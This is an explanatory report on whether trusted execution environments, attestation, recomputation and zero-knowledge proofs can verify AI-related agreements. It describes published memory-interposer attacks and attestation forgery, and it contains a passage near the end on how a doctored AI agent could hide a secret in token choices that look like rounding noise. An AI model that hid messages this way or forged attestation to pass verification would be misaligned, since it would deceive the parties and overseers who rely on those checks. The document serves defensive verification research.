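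The vendors sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released firmware to counter another attack that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But firmware can't replace the circuits that encrypt memory, and four recent attacks exploit weaknesses in those circuits. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the newer one.

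| Attack | Made public | Memory | Weakness | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Deterministic encryption | A stolen attestation key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | No freshness | Access to SGX memory; broken attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Deterministic encryption | A stolen Intel key that can vouch for any SGX or TDX report |
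| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | No freshness | A false measurement in a valid TDX report |

### Matching ciphertexts to values

Server processors encrypt memory without a counter, so a value produces the same ciphertext each time it is written to the same address. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without being able to decrypt it. Suppose a program handles a secret number one digit at a time and stores each digit at the same address. An observer who knows which ciphertext each of the ten digits produces there, and then sees the ciphertexts for 4, 9 and 4, learns that the secret is 494.

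In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer to build such a dictionary. Intel notes that the method works on data with few possible values. According to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025), the researchers used the dictionary to obtain the key that Intel's own enclave uses to sign attestation reports.

That key is far too long to appear in a dictionary, but the processor handles the numbers involved in signing in small pieces. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, every signature uses a new secret number k. If d is the signing key, h the hash of the message, n a public constant, and r and s the two halves of the signature, then

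s = (h + r × d) / k, calculated modulo n.

The message hash h and the signature values r and s are public, so an observer who learns k, the secret number used for a single signature, can compute the private key d. The signing program processes k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a small table. An observer can learn k by matching the ciphertexts of the selected entries to the table. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an Intel key from a single signing operation.

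Code that uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is protects against TDXRay but doesn't prevent this, because the values at those addresses still repeat. On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from code written this way and running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor didn't help, because the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires. B might therefore be able to steal the pricing program's own private key and decrypt A's reserve price without forging anything.

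Earlier work estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly by buying second-hand, and say that a hobbyist could do the same. Their Intel machine was fully up to date, so requiring a higher minimum firmware version would not have protected A.

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without compromising a GPU. Only the CPU's report shows which software is using the GPU, so once they could forge the CPU's report, they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They passed the check while running a language-model application without TEE protection. In an agreement about AI models, B could likewise present a report from one genuine GPU while running the model on hardware A had never checked.

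### Old data that passes as current

An interposer can also change the traffic to memory and, because these processors don't check freshness, it can do so without decrypting anything.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to secretly redirect protected addresses to other places in memory. This lets an attacker save encrypted data and restore it later. According to Keysight, the researchers copied a trusted enclave's ciphertext into their own enclave, where the processor decrypted it for them. They also broke AMD's attestation by reusing the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the interposer at $50.

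DDR5 memory uses a different command format that makes this redirection impractical. The newer attack, DDRop, makes chosen writes disappear instead. B could use it to prevent the pricing program's "used" flag from being set, and so query the program repeatedly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that parts cost $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and research.

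On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked the encrypted tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can use. Intel's TDX module blanks each new table before using it. If that write never reaches memory, the table keeps its old contents, which the processor treats as valid entries. The researchers used this to give their own virtual machine access to any address in the server's memory, and the attack worked every time.

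The next steps in the attack depended on which of TDX's two protections against altered memory was on. In logical integrity mode, the default, the attackers read another virtual machine's private memory. They could also switch that machine into debug mode, and each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working. They could then copy its memory and restore the original setting. The machine's attestation status stayed the same throughout.

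Cryptographic integrity mode stops an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, because the check value for its memory depends on a key that the attacker's machine doesn't use. But the attacker can still forge the launch measurement of a virtual machine they started, because TDX encrypts that measurement with the machine's own key. The false value passes the check, and the TDX module includes it in a valid report.

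The stronger mode is therefore a real improvement for a cloud customer worried about other tenants or a rogue administrator. It helps A much less, because B starts the virtual machine. In either mode, B can run an altered pricing program, replace its measurement with the reference hash, and pass A's check.

DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP. However, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact there as more limited, and De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged reports only for TDX. This is little reason to prefer AMD, because *Mior* demonstrated that an attacker can forge AMD's reports with software alone.

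According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack of this kind to alter memory on DDR5 servers. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to observe it, and someone checking the server might notice the slowdown. DDRop runs at full speed, and its designs are public.

### One stolen key can vouch for any machine

To use DDRop, B has to keep a tampered server running. A stolen key is more convenient because B can use it anywhere. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they stole to sign a report about any program on any computer, even one without a TEE.

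B could buy a second-hand processor of the right type and extract its key in a laboratory, without touching the server that A thinks it is dealing with. Reports signed with that key would carry a genuine certificate and list current firmware. If A accepts any genuine chip, it can't tell whether a report came from a TEE or from someone holding the key.

This makes the number of accepted chips important. Suppose each chip independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having lost its key:

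| Chips that A accepts | Chance that at least one key is stolen |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

A is actually worse off than this, because thefts aren't random. Anyone who wants to cheat can attack a chip they own, and under an open policy they only need to succeed once.

Stealing a key from one machine can also expose secrets on machines that nobody has attacked. Secret is a blockchain network meant to keep its contracts confidential, and its tokens were worth about $57 million. All the computers that validate its transactions shared one master key, and each kept a copy in an SGX enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one computer's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. If many AI agents share a TEE-based agreement, each should have its own key, so that one stolen key exposes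 as little as possible.

### When cheating is worth $10 million

Suppose the gain g in the earlier deterrence condition, g < c + pF, is $10 million. The $159 for parts is 0.0016 per cent of that, so the cost of forging, c, is almost entirely the cost of skilled people's time. The costs and chances of detection in this table are assumptions:

| Where the server is | Cost of the attack | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
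|---|---|---|---|
| B's premises, using a published design | $50,000 | 1% | $995 million |
| B's premises, using a method B developed | $300,000 | 1% | $970 million |
| B's premises, in a sealed and inspected case | $300,000 | 50% | $19.4 million |
| A cloud company's data centre, with a bribed technician | $500,000 | 20% | $47.5 million |

A penalty of nearly $1 billion would do little to deter a firm worth $200 million, which would go bankrupt long before paying it. Making the attack six times as expensive lowers the necessary penalty by less than 3 per cent. Raising the chance of detection from 1 to 50 per cent lowers it by 98 per cent, to about $20 million, which B could put into escrow for a large licence deal. Attestation can't provide that detection, so A has to get it from whoever controls the building.

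### Putting the server in a third party's building

The simplest defence is to run the program on a machine that neither firm can touch. Rezabek and colleagues propose treating the data centre as a disinterested third party that both sides trust. They argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business by carrying out a physical attack than it could gain.

This costs almost nothing for the licence deal, because the pricing program runs for seconds and renting a server with a TEE can cost less than a dollar an hour. Moving is much harder for an AI company that has spent billions on its own clusters. It would also have to keep its model's weights in another company's building.

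Both firms still have to trust the cloud company's staff, its suppliers, and any government that can give it orders. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop could be installed by an insider, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by the authorities. The attacker needs only one short visit and can do the rest through software. KU Leuven (2025) gives similar examples for Battering RAM and says the attack leaves no trace. The guards therefore have to protect the server from the moment it leaves the factory.

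The argument about reputation also assumes that the cloud company is disinterested, which is false if the company is B or owns part of B. Rival states would have trouble finding any company that both consider neutral. They could instead post guards from both sides at the data centre. At $40 an hour, two guards around the clock would cost about $700,000 a year, which is small compared with a data centre worth billions. It would be harder to persuade a state to let foreign guards stand next to some of its most secret computers.

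### Proving which machine sent the report

A also needs evidence that the server is in the guarded building. A normal attestation report doesn't show where the chip is, so B could promise to use a cloud company and then run the program on a server in its own basement.

A can start with a list of accepted chips. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began accepting only processors known to be in secure places or checking that a machine belongs to a cloud provider. Intel says platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control. In the more formal version, which Intel calls Platform Ownership Endorsement, the owner signs a statement that ties a chip's identifier to the owner's name.

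With such a list, a key from B's second-hand processor is useless. B has to attack a listed chip, and those are under guard. The cloud company has to add every replacement chip to the list and remove every chip that leaves the building. If it sells an old server and forgets to remove the chip from the list, the buyer can extract a key that A will still accept. A must also trust the company to keep the list honestly.

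Measuring network delay is a weaker alternative. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the question must have come from within about 100 kilometres. This can show that a computer is in the right region, but it may not distinguish the data centre from B's office if both are in the same city. Rezabek and colleagues also note that ordinary network noise makes such measurements inaccurate.

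Their own system ties the TEE's report to a second chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose certificate comes from the cloud company. In its stricter version, it works like this:

1. When the server starts, the TPM records the hashes of the firmware and hypervisor.
2. The host software creates a signing key that works only if those hashes match the approved versions.
3. The program in the TEE puts a hash of the matching public key into its attestation report.
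4. A checks the TEE's report, a second report signed with the new key, and the certificate from the cloud company. The two reports must contain the same nonce and agree about the software that started.

The third step is meant to stop B from running the program on its own machine while forwarding all TPM queries to a genuine server in the cloud. Without this step, both reports could be genuine but come from different machines.

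Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud and report low overhead. They also proved their protocol secure, assuming that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the chip makers' keys are safe. If B has a stolen Intel key, the second assumption fails. B could then rent a genuine server in the cloud, obtain real TPM evidence from it, and forge a TEE report to match it. A should therefore also check that the processor named in the TEE report is on the cloud company's list.

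This version also shows A which hypervisor the server is running. If A recognises the hypervisor and knows that it doesn't monitor memory accesses, B has fewer opportunities for software attacks such as TDXRay. If the cloud company runs both the hypervisor and a simulated TPM, as it does for most customers, A has to trust the company about which hypervisor is running.

The design doesn't yet work on every TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the extendable registers that the design compares with the TPM's record, and Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercially available hardware with Arm's equivalent. The TPM's certificate can also reveal the cloud region, which B may want to hide. Rezabek and colleagues suggest letting the program in the TEE compare the evidence and give A only the result, but A would then rely on the TEE for the location check too.

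### Sealing a server that stays with B

If B's server can't be moved, a third party could seal it in place. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for a server on private premises with a tamper-evident case and a record of intrusions, much as Apple inspects and seals its own servers.

A seal shows an inspector that someone has opened the case, but it doesn't stop B from opening it. If inspectors come every 30 days and B breaks the seal at a random time, forged reports can pass for 15 days on average before an inspector finds the broken seal. That is too late to keep a reserve price secret, but it may be early enough for a treaty on training large models if the forbidden training takes months.

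Sealed servers also have to be opened for repair. If 1 per cent of 10,000 servers need repair in a month, the authority has to witness 100 repairs. A has to trust that the witnesses can spot a small added circuit board, and that B can't open a seal and restore it perfectly. A firm may find restoring a seal difficult, but a state's intelligence service would have the time and motive to practise.

### Looking for the device when the server starts

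A processor can test its memory for tampering before it starts any confidential virtual machine. The test adds little overhead. BadRAM, a predecessor of Battering RAM, used about $10 of equipment to make two addresses lead to the same memory. Wilke's dissertation explains that this let attackers forge attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP, while Intel's SGX and TDX blocked the attack by checking for duplicate addresses at startup. AMD then released firmware fixes. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also recommends memory modules with locked configuration data and good physical security.

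Battering RAM gets around these checks because its interposer behaves normally at first and begins redirecting addresses later, at the flip of a switch, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). Repeating the checks at random times might catch it, but would not reveal an interposer that only observes memory traffic. DDRop would also pass a search for duplicate addresses, because it doesn't create any. A startup check is worth having against cheap, known attacks, but A still has to trust that nobody has a device the check wasn't designed to find.

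### Redesigning the memory protection

The tree of counters in Intel's first SGX processors prevented both kinds of failure, but it takes too much space and time on a server with a large memory.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead design that protects the connection between processor and memory module, so that the processor doesn't have to check a large tree. It also describes how an attacker could leave stale data in memory by manipulating the command and address signals, four years before DDRop interfered with commands on real servers. Any design that protects only the data on the wires can therefore still fail, and the memory modules may have to take part in the check. A would then have to trust the modules' makers as well.

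A chipmaker could also put the memory in the same package as the processor, as NVIDIA does with its GPUs. But that memory is expensive, and a server's main memory normally sits in separate modules that the owner can replace.

Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update, according to Chuang and colleagues. Better protection therefore requires new chips, and perhaps new memory modules. A can insist on those in a future contract, but a treaty that covers servers already installed would have to rely on guards, lists and seals until the owners replace those servers.

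## Trusting the chip maker

The chip maker decides which keys count as genuine, so A's software can accept a false report even if B's server is in a guarded building, nobody has tampered with it, and its firmware has no flaws. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid report for any program without having the chip.

An insider at the chip maker could forge an attestation report with a laptop. The insider generates an ordinary key pair, gets the company's certification system to certify the public key, and gives the private key to B. B can then sign a report that contains every value A expects and passes every check in A's procedure, even though B has no TEE. The maker can create as many of these false identities as it wants, whereas someone who steals a key from a chip in use gets only one.

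A can reasonably accept this risk in the licence deal, unless B is the chip maker or works closely with it. The maker would gain little by helping B learn one reserve price and could lose much of its server business. A treaty, though, gives a government a reason to intervene, and governments can order companies to cooperate in secret. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and ensured they could read messages from many of them.

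### From factory secret to certificate

Makers differ in the details, but a chip's identity generally depends on these steps:

| Step | What should happen | What the company or its government could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the secret | The factory or the chip generates a random number | Keep a copy, or generate numbers it can predict |
| Storing the secret | The factory burns it into one chip | Put the same secret into a second device |
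| Deriving the attestation key | Firmware signed by the maker computes the key from the secret | Sign special firmware that reveals the key or reports a false measurement |
| Certifying the key | The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key | Certify a key that belongs to no chip |
| Guarding the root key | The maker keeps it in a secure facility | Use it to create a whole chain of false certificates |
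| Revoking and updating | The maker lists stolen keys and flawed firmware | Leave a stolen key or a known flaw off the list |

A cannot detect any of these from the report. If the maker had to publish every certificate in a transparency log, false ones would be on record. But a certificate for an invented chip would look like any other, so somebody would have to check the log against the chips the maker had actually produced. A copied secret would not appear in the log.

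In a treaty, which side has to worry depends on who made the chips. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would have to trust the chips' attestation reports, which the American government might be able to forge. American inspectors checking a Chinese data centre with the same chips would have less reason to doubt the reports, but China would have reason to fear that the chips leaked its secrets.

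### What an inspector can see in a chip

The maker could let inspectors read its designs and visit its factories. Gloria Z points out that everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors instead of the maker. The finished chip may also differ from the design the inspectors read.

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how to make one without adding transistors or wires, by changing the dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. The change can leave a transistor permanently on or off while all the chip's wiring layers look correct.

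They applied this to a random number generator based on one of Intel's, which uses the AES cipher to scramble its internal state into 128-bit numbers. Becker (2013) explained in a talk that the trojan fixes most of this state, leaving only 32 bits random. The output still passes a standard set of statistical tests, but it has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in less than five seconds.

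If B's chip had this trojan, the pricing program could generate a key that B could guess. B could then decrypt A's reserve price, even though the measurement and the signature would both be genuine.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) used an electron microscope to show changed dopants on a chip built for the purpose. Becker and colleagues had assumed a year earlier that a microscope could not show them. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, then tried to check whole chips. One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and another compared electron microscope images with the original layouts. They found the results encouraging, but the second team missed some changes on the smallest chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations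 in microchips*. Current AI chips are made with much finer processes than these. The comparison also assumes that the original layout is trustworthy, so it finds only changes made after the design was finished.

Inspectors have to take a chip apart to image it this way, so they can check only a sample. If one chip in a hundred had a trojan and the imaging never missed one, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time. If B had a single altered chip among 10,000, the same sample would include it only 3 per cent of the time. Sampling can therefore deter a maker from putting a trojan into every chip, but it is unlikely to catch a few altered ones. Imaging also cannot show whether somebody at the factory kept a copy of a key.

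### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control has had a similar problem since the late 1980s. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real. They can measure its radiation, but the measurements would reveal how the warhead works. Engineers designed information barriers, devices that take the measurement and display only "pass" or "fail". The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it.

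*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of work had produced several prototypes but no widely accepted system. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Most projects aimed for simplicity, but one used a computer running a version of Windows XP.

In *Trusted Processor*, a joint paper by Russian and American weapons scientists, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) worried about a "hidden switch" that lets a device work correctly in tests and give false results in use. They thought inspectors could find such a switch in software by checking every instruction. Hardware was harder to check, because a chip's documentation doesn't show the actual structures in the silicon, and even if it did, nobody could quickly confirm that it was accurate.

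Since they couldn't rule out a hidden switch, they tried to stop anyone from activating it. They proposed a shielded metal case to block outside signals, with sensors that would erase the memory if someone tampered with the case. This would help much less with an AI server, which has to accept outside messages to work, because B could disguise the activating signal as an ordinary request.

Kütt and Glaser instead used an Apple IIe computer to build an information barrier around a much simpler processor, the 6502, which dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. The chip's designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a treaty device that nobody had yet imagined, and hobbyists have since reconstructed its whole circuit. The device clearly distinguished two slightly different radioactive sources in tests that measured each source 150 times, for two to three minutes at a time. But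 NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502, so this approach cannot produce a chip that runs a large AI model.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) avoided electronics where they could. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, they compared objects using neutron detectors that contain none. This works for warheads because inspectors only need to know what the object is, but inspectors of an AI system need to know what a computer did, so they can't leave the computer out.

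### Should rivals look for a chip they both trust?

Gloria Z thinks that open hardware designs could eventually make TEEs good enough for AI governance. Parties that distrust each other already use the same encryption methods and operating systems that anyone can inspect, and she expects security hardware to follow. Companies also have a commercial reason to make TEEs easier to audit, because they want customers to believe their privacy promises. She wrote this during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's position.

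MIRI researcher Cankaya gives nearly the opposite advice in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft open to corrections. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust, and that each state instead rely on chips made at home to check the other's results. Cankaya argues that nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions, and that even the parts that turn light from a fibre-optic cable into bits contain chips that would need the same scrutiny.

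Cankaya cites the nuclear experience and says that dopant trojans are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Sugawara and colleagues' result contradicts the second claim, at least for the chip they tested. The nuclear record is stronger evidence, because those engineers failed to agree on devices far simpler than an AI chip. But it doesn't show that agreement is impossible, because information barriers had almost no buyers, while demand for confidential computing funds a great deal of security research.

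Gloria Z and Cankaya disagree more about where to put the effort than about today's chips. Gloria Z lists trust in the makers' keys among the problems with no settled solution. She describes a path the industry could take over many years, whereas Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. For a treaty in the next few years, Cankaya's advice is safer, because an open design published tomorrow would not make the chips already in data centres more trustworthy. Two firms making an agreement need that advice less, since neither can usually order a chip maker to cheat.

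### Chips built to enforce an agreement

Some researchers want chips designed for governance from the start. The best-known proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design by Petrie and colleagues that Ansari (2026) summarises in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A second processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitors every instruction and all data going to and from the AI chip. It could count the chip's operations, record its uses, and stop it if its licence expired. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

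This design would monitor all the work on a chip, while an ordinary attestation report covers one program. It would also let auditors concentrate on the small processor that enforces the rules instead of the whole AI chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip.

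Petrie has also proposed building the controls into the AI chip itself, as thousands of small blocks that each stop part of the chip unless they receive a valid licence. With 10,000 blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but because the blocks are spread out, they would have no protective enclosure. A cheaper option would use GPUs' existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the weakest option, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

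Lead time is a serious obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that research should start before governments know exactly which rules they will want.

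Waiting could also make the new features harder to require. Very few companies can currently make advanced AI chips, so governments would need to deal with only those companies, but Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking as more manufacturers catch up. However, O'Gara and colleagues note that most of these companies are in countries allied with the United States. This gives China a reason to distrust the features.

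Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve certain licences. That would stop one government from switching off another's chips through the official procedure. But the maker would still create the keys, and the factory could still add a trojan, so FlexHEG needs the same remedies as an ordinary TEE.

### Open designs

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a hardware root of trust. Gloria Z mentions that Chromebooks already use hardware from such projects, and the FlexHEG reports recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the second processor. With an open design, A could look for flaws in the logic that takes the measurement, or pay someone else to do it.

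But A would see only a small part of the chip's design. On a server processor, the design of the circuits that encrypt memory and keep virtual machines apart would usually remain secret, and the most damaging attacks of 2025 and 2026 often exploited those circuits or their connection to the root of trust. A also can't tell from an open design whether the factory followed it, or who has copies of the keys.

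### Keys that come from the chip itself

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. A chip can derive its secret key from this output, so the factory never has to generate the key or burn it in. This removes the easiest opportunity to copy the key. Gloria Z suggests using PUFs to reduce the need to trust chip makers with keys.

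A chip with a PUF still needs a certificate. Someone has to read the chip's public key and confirm that it came from a genuine chip, and a dishonest maker could instead certify a key generated on a laptop. The factory could also build a circuit that imitates a PUF but produces an output the maker knows. Cankaya accepts PUFs as one layer of defence but not as the only one.

### More than one certificate

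A could also require a second party to certify the key. Under a treaty, inspectors from both states could watch each chip start for the first time, read its public key, and sign their own certificate. The verifier would accept only reports from keys with both certificates. If each certifier had an independent 5 per cent chance of certifying a false key, the chance that both did so would be 0.25 per cent.

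Requiring both certificates makes it much harder to pass off a made-up chip as real. It doesn't help if a real chip's key leaks, because both certificates would still be valid even though someone else has the key. Firmware signed by the maker could also report a false measurement after the inspectors had left. And each certifier could block the agreement by refusing to sign, so the treaty would need a rule for replacing a broken chip when one side objects.

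### Reports from two makers

The verifier could also require evidence from two makers' chips. Both chips have to run the program on the same inputs, and the verifier should accept the result only if they agree. Without this comparison, a second report adds little, because B could run the agreed program on one machine and do the real work on the other. If one chip is uncompromised, the comparison exposes a false price from the other. But either chip could leak A's reserve price, just as any of several makers' TEEs could leak secret weights tested on them.

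*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a different division of responsibility for nuclear inspections. The host supplies the information barrier's hardware, which handles secret measurements, and the inspectors supply its firmware. Each side also brings its own device for receiving the result. The host can be more confident that its own hardware won't leak, and the inspectors know which program they supplied, but they still have to check that the host's hardware runs it faithfully.

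The benefit of a second maker depends on how independent the two are. Suppose each maker's report has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are false is only 1 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent limit in the earlier treaty example. But if there is also a 3 per cent chance that one government or factory has compromised both, the chance that both are false rises to about 4 per cent, so the state should not sign.

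AMD and Intel would be a poor pair for a treaty with China, since the US government could put pressure on both. An American and a Chinese chip would be better, although the Chinese maker Hygon began with a design licensed from AMD, so its chips could share old flaws with AMD's. With large AI models, chips from different makers can also round the same calculation slightly differently, so two machines running the agreed program may give different answers.

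## Checking the result by recomputation or proof

A can also check B's output without relying on B's chip. Another machine can run the agreed program again on the same inputs, or B can supply a mathematical proof that the output is correct. A stolen attestation key would not help B pass either check, and A no longer needs the maker of B's chip to be honest.

### Running the work again

Recomputation takes four steps:

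1. B declares the program, the inputs and the output, and sends A a hash of each. For long computations, B also sends hashes of intermediate results.
2. A picks some pieces of the work at random.
3. B hands over the data for those pieces, and A checks it against the hashes.
4. A machine that A relies on repeats the pieces and compares the results.

A must receive the hashes before choosing which pieces to check. If B knew the choice beforehand, it could compute only those pieces properly. How many pieces A needs to check depends on how much cheating it wants to catch.

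The comparison is simple if an honest machine always gets the same result. The pricing program always gives the same result because it uses whole numbers. Language models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

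A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors in a way that depends on the GPU model, the software and the number of other requests it is handling, so the same sum can give slightly different results. A tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, which then changes the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

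Rounding can also change the model before anyone uses it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines model files quantised for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Two honest people quantising the same model could get different files because some builds round once after a multiplication and an addition, while others round after each. One compiler setting removed the differences on all the tested platforms with almost no loss of quality, but in September 2026 it was not yet the default.

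### Verde and identical results

Engineers can remove the differences between GPUs' results by fixing the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many products. RepOps computes many of these sums at once but always adds the terms of each sum in the same order, so different GPUs get the same bits.

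RepOps makes the GPU less efficient. On NVIDIA's A100, a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 58 per cent longer to run, and one with 8 billion took 98 per cent longer. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while companies usually run large models on several GPUs, using numbers with fewer bits.

With identical results, A can settle a dispute between two providers without repeating all their work. Suppose B and another company, C, both train a model for 8,000 steps and report different final weights. Verde finds the error like this:

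1. Each company sends A hashes of the model at 20 points during training. A finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The companies rerun those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. They rerun these to find the single step where they first disagree.
3. For that step, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as one matrix multiplication. A finds the first operation on which they disagree.
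4. A carries out that operation and rejects the company that got it wrong.

The companies rerun about 5 per cent of the training, and A needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model.

A gets the correct result if at least one of the two providers is honest, but sees no dispute if both report the same false result. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a data centre. An inspector can act as the second provider to avoid relying on a stranger's honesty, but must then pay for a second full run or check only samples.

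### Results that are nearly the same

When A can't demand identical results, it can ask whether the differences look like ordinary rounding. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test for this called Token-DiFR. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed to choose tokens. The verifier feeds the finished reply into its own copy of the model, which can process all the tokens together and often handles three to five times as many per second as when it writes them. For each token it then computes

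d = maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T gₜ).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is a random number determined by the seed, and the temperature T sets how much randomness affects the choice. Token t is the one the provider sent. If the verifier would have chosen the same token, d is 0. Otherwise, d is how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's choice. The verifier averages d over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

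Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The test detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits with almost perfect accuracy within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a model with only its stored working data rounded to 8 bits.

Smaller changes could go undetected. For one of the three models tested, the standard test missed both a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a bug that made the software choose randomly between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time when the verifier had to allow for several kinds of GPU. It caught both when the verifier used the same setup as the provider. Combining the scores differently also helped.

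A user can try this on an open model today by requesting replies at temperature 0, which need no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all other requests.

A tolerance also leaves room for cheating. Suppose a doctored agent can choose between two plausible tokens at 2 per cent of positions without arousing suspicion. In a draft contract of 1,000 tokens, it then has 20 such choices, enough to encode any of about a million numbers. It could encode A's limit in the wording of the draft, and the changes would pass as rounding differences. Exact comparison would catch them, which is a good reason to use software like RepOps when secrets are at stake.

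The verifier also needs the model's weights, so users of a secret model can't run this test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes repeating the work inside a TEE to keep the weights private. The provider then has to trust that TEE. If the TEE were in A's building, A could attack it to steal the weights, so the two firms would again need to house it in a neutral place.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

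A zero-knowledge proof convinces A that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a language model, the statement is roughly "the model with this published commitment gives this reply to this prompt". The commitment works like a hash of the weights, so B can't switch to other weights once B has published it.

To make a proof, B runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. B records every intermediate value and commits to this record too. The proof software then derives random numbers from a hash of the commitments, so B can't choose them. It uses these numbers to test whether the record follows the model's rules.

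A random test can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Suppose B claims to have multiplied two matrices:

M = [1 2; 3 4], N = [5 6; 7 8], claimed product P = [19 23; 43 50].

The semicolons separate the rows. The 23 should be 22. A picks the random vector r = (3, 5) and computes Nr = (45, 61), then M(Nr) = (167, 379). If P were correct, Pr would equal M(Nr), but it is (172, 379), so A rejects the claim. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. If A picks each entry of r at random from 2 billion numbers, a false product has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

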